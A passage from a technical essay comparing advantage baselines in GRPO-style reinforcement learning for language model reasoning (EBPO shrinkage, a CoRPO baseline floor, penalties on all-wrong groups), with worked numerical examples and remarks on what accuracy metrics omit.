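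*EBPO* (2026), short for Empirical Bayes Policy Optimization, keeps the group but pulls its average toward a running average over all prompts. This is called shrinkage. The idea is that a score of 0 out of 8 is probably partly bad luck, and the policy's overall record helps to judge how much. The baseline is

(1 − w) · group average + w · overall average

In the standard version of this estimator, w is the sampling variance of the group average divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of true success rates between prompts. If the sampling variance of one response is 0.16, the average of a group of eight has a variance of 0.02. With a variance of 0.08 between prompts, w is 0.2. For a group of 64, w falls to about 0.03, so shrinkage matters mainly for small groups.

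Suppose the overall success rate is 0.4. After eight failures, the baseline is 0.08 instead of 0, and each response gets an advantage of −0.08. After eight successes, the baseline is 0.88, and each response gets an advantage of +0.12. Unanimous groups therefore produce updates again, though these are small before any normalization.

With groups of eight, EBPO's average gain over GRPO was 11.28%. That is much more than the variance calculation would suggest, because even a perfect baseline reduces the noise at this group size by only about an eighth. The new updates from unanimous groups may account for part of the gain, but the average alone doesn't show whether they do.

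Shrinkage makes the baseline more accurate for typical prompts but can make it less accurate for unusual ones. With the numbers above, a prompt with a true success rate of 5% gets an average baseline of 0.12. This baseline varies less than the plain group average, but its expected squared error is 0.009 instead of 0.006 because it is too high on average. For a prompt near the overall average, shrinkage cuts the error by about a third. The unusual prompts can include the hardest problems in a training set, which may be the ones a trainer cares about most.

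### A floor under the baseline

*CoRPO* addresses the case where every response in a group is poor and GRPO still reinforces the best of them. CoRPO's baseline is the group average or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher.

For example, graded rewards might range from 0 to 1, with a floor of 0.5 on the baseline. A group with rewards of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average of 0.2, so subtracting the average gives the best response an advantage of +0.2. With the floor, the best response gets −0.1 and the others get larger penalties. Once the group average is above 0.5, the floor has no effect and each response is compared with the group average as usual.

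This problem doesn't arise with right-or-wrong marks, and a floor would only change the sizes of the advantages. In a group of eight with one success, a floor of 0.5 gives the success +0.5 instead of +0.875, and each failure −0.5 instead of −0.125. The advantages then sum to −3 instead of zero, so the update mostly pushes probability away from what the policy sampled, without specifying where it should go.

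On a hard task with graded rewards, every response may fall below the floor for a long time, so even a useful step toward a full solution gets no positive credit. Ding and colleagues found that flawed correct answers helped early in training, which suggests that removing such partial credit hurts learning. But Chung and colleagues found that a high baseline kept their policies from settling on a mediocre option. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon the policy starts to produce acceptable responses.

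### The role of all-wrong groups

SPO, EBPO and a floor all penalize responses when every attempt at a prompt fails. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) gives a reason to be careful with this. In its ablations, GRPO's main advantage over simpler methods came from discarding prompts whose responses were all wrong. Normalizing the rewards mattered little in comparison.

These findings can be compatible because the penalties differ in size. If a wrong answer earns −1 and there is no baseline, every response to an unsolved prompt gets −1. For a prompt with an estimated success rate of 0.1, SPO gives a failure only −0.1 before normalization. The shrinkage example gives −0.08, and a floor of 0.5 gives −0.5. The floor therefore comes closest to the updates that Xiong and colleagues found were best removed. Varying only the penalty on all-wrong groups would show how large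 it can be before it does harm.

### What accuracy leaves out

The finding that normalization matters little is about performance on tasks with fixed answers. In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic forecasting task, dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts extremely overconfident, a problem that accuracy alone would not have shown.

Nearly all the experiments on group size and baselines counted only correct final answers. This includes those by Cheng and colleagues, who separated reliability from coverage, and Wu and colleagues, who measured pass@32. None of these experiments checked whether correct responses came from guesses or sound reasoning, how often the model hedged, or which of several valid methods it came to prefer. Groups of 2 and groups of 16 might therefore reach similar published accuracy with different mixtures of these behaviors.
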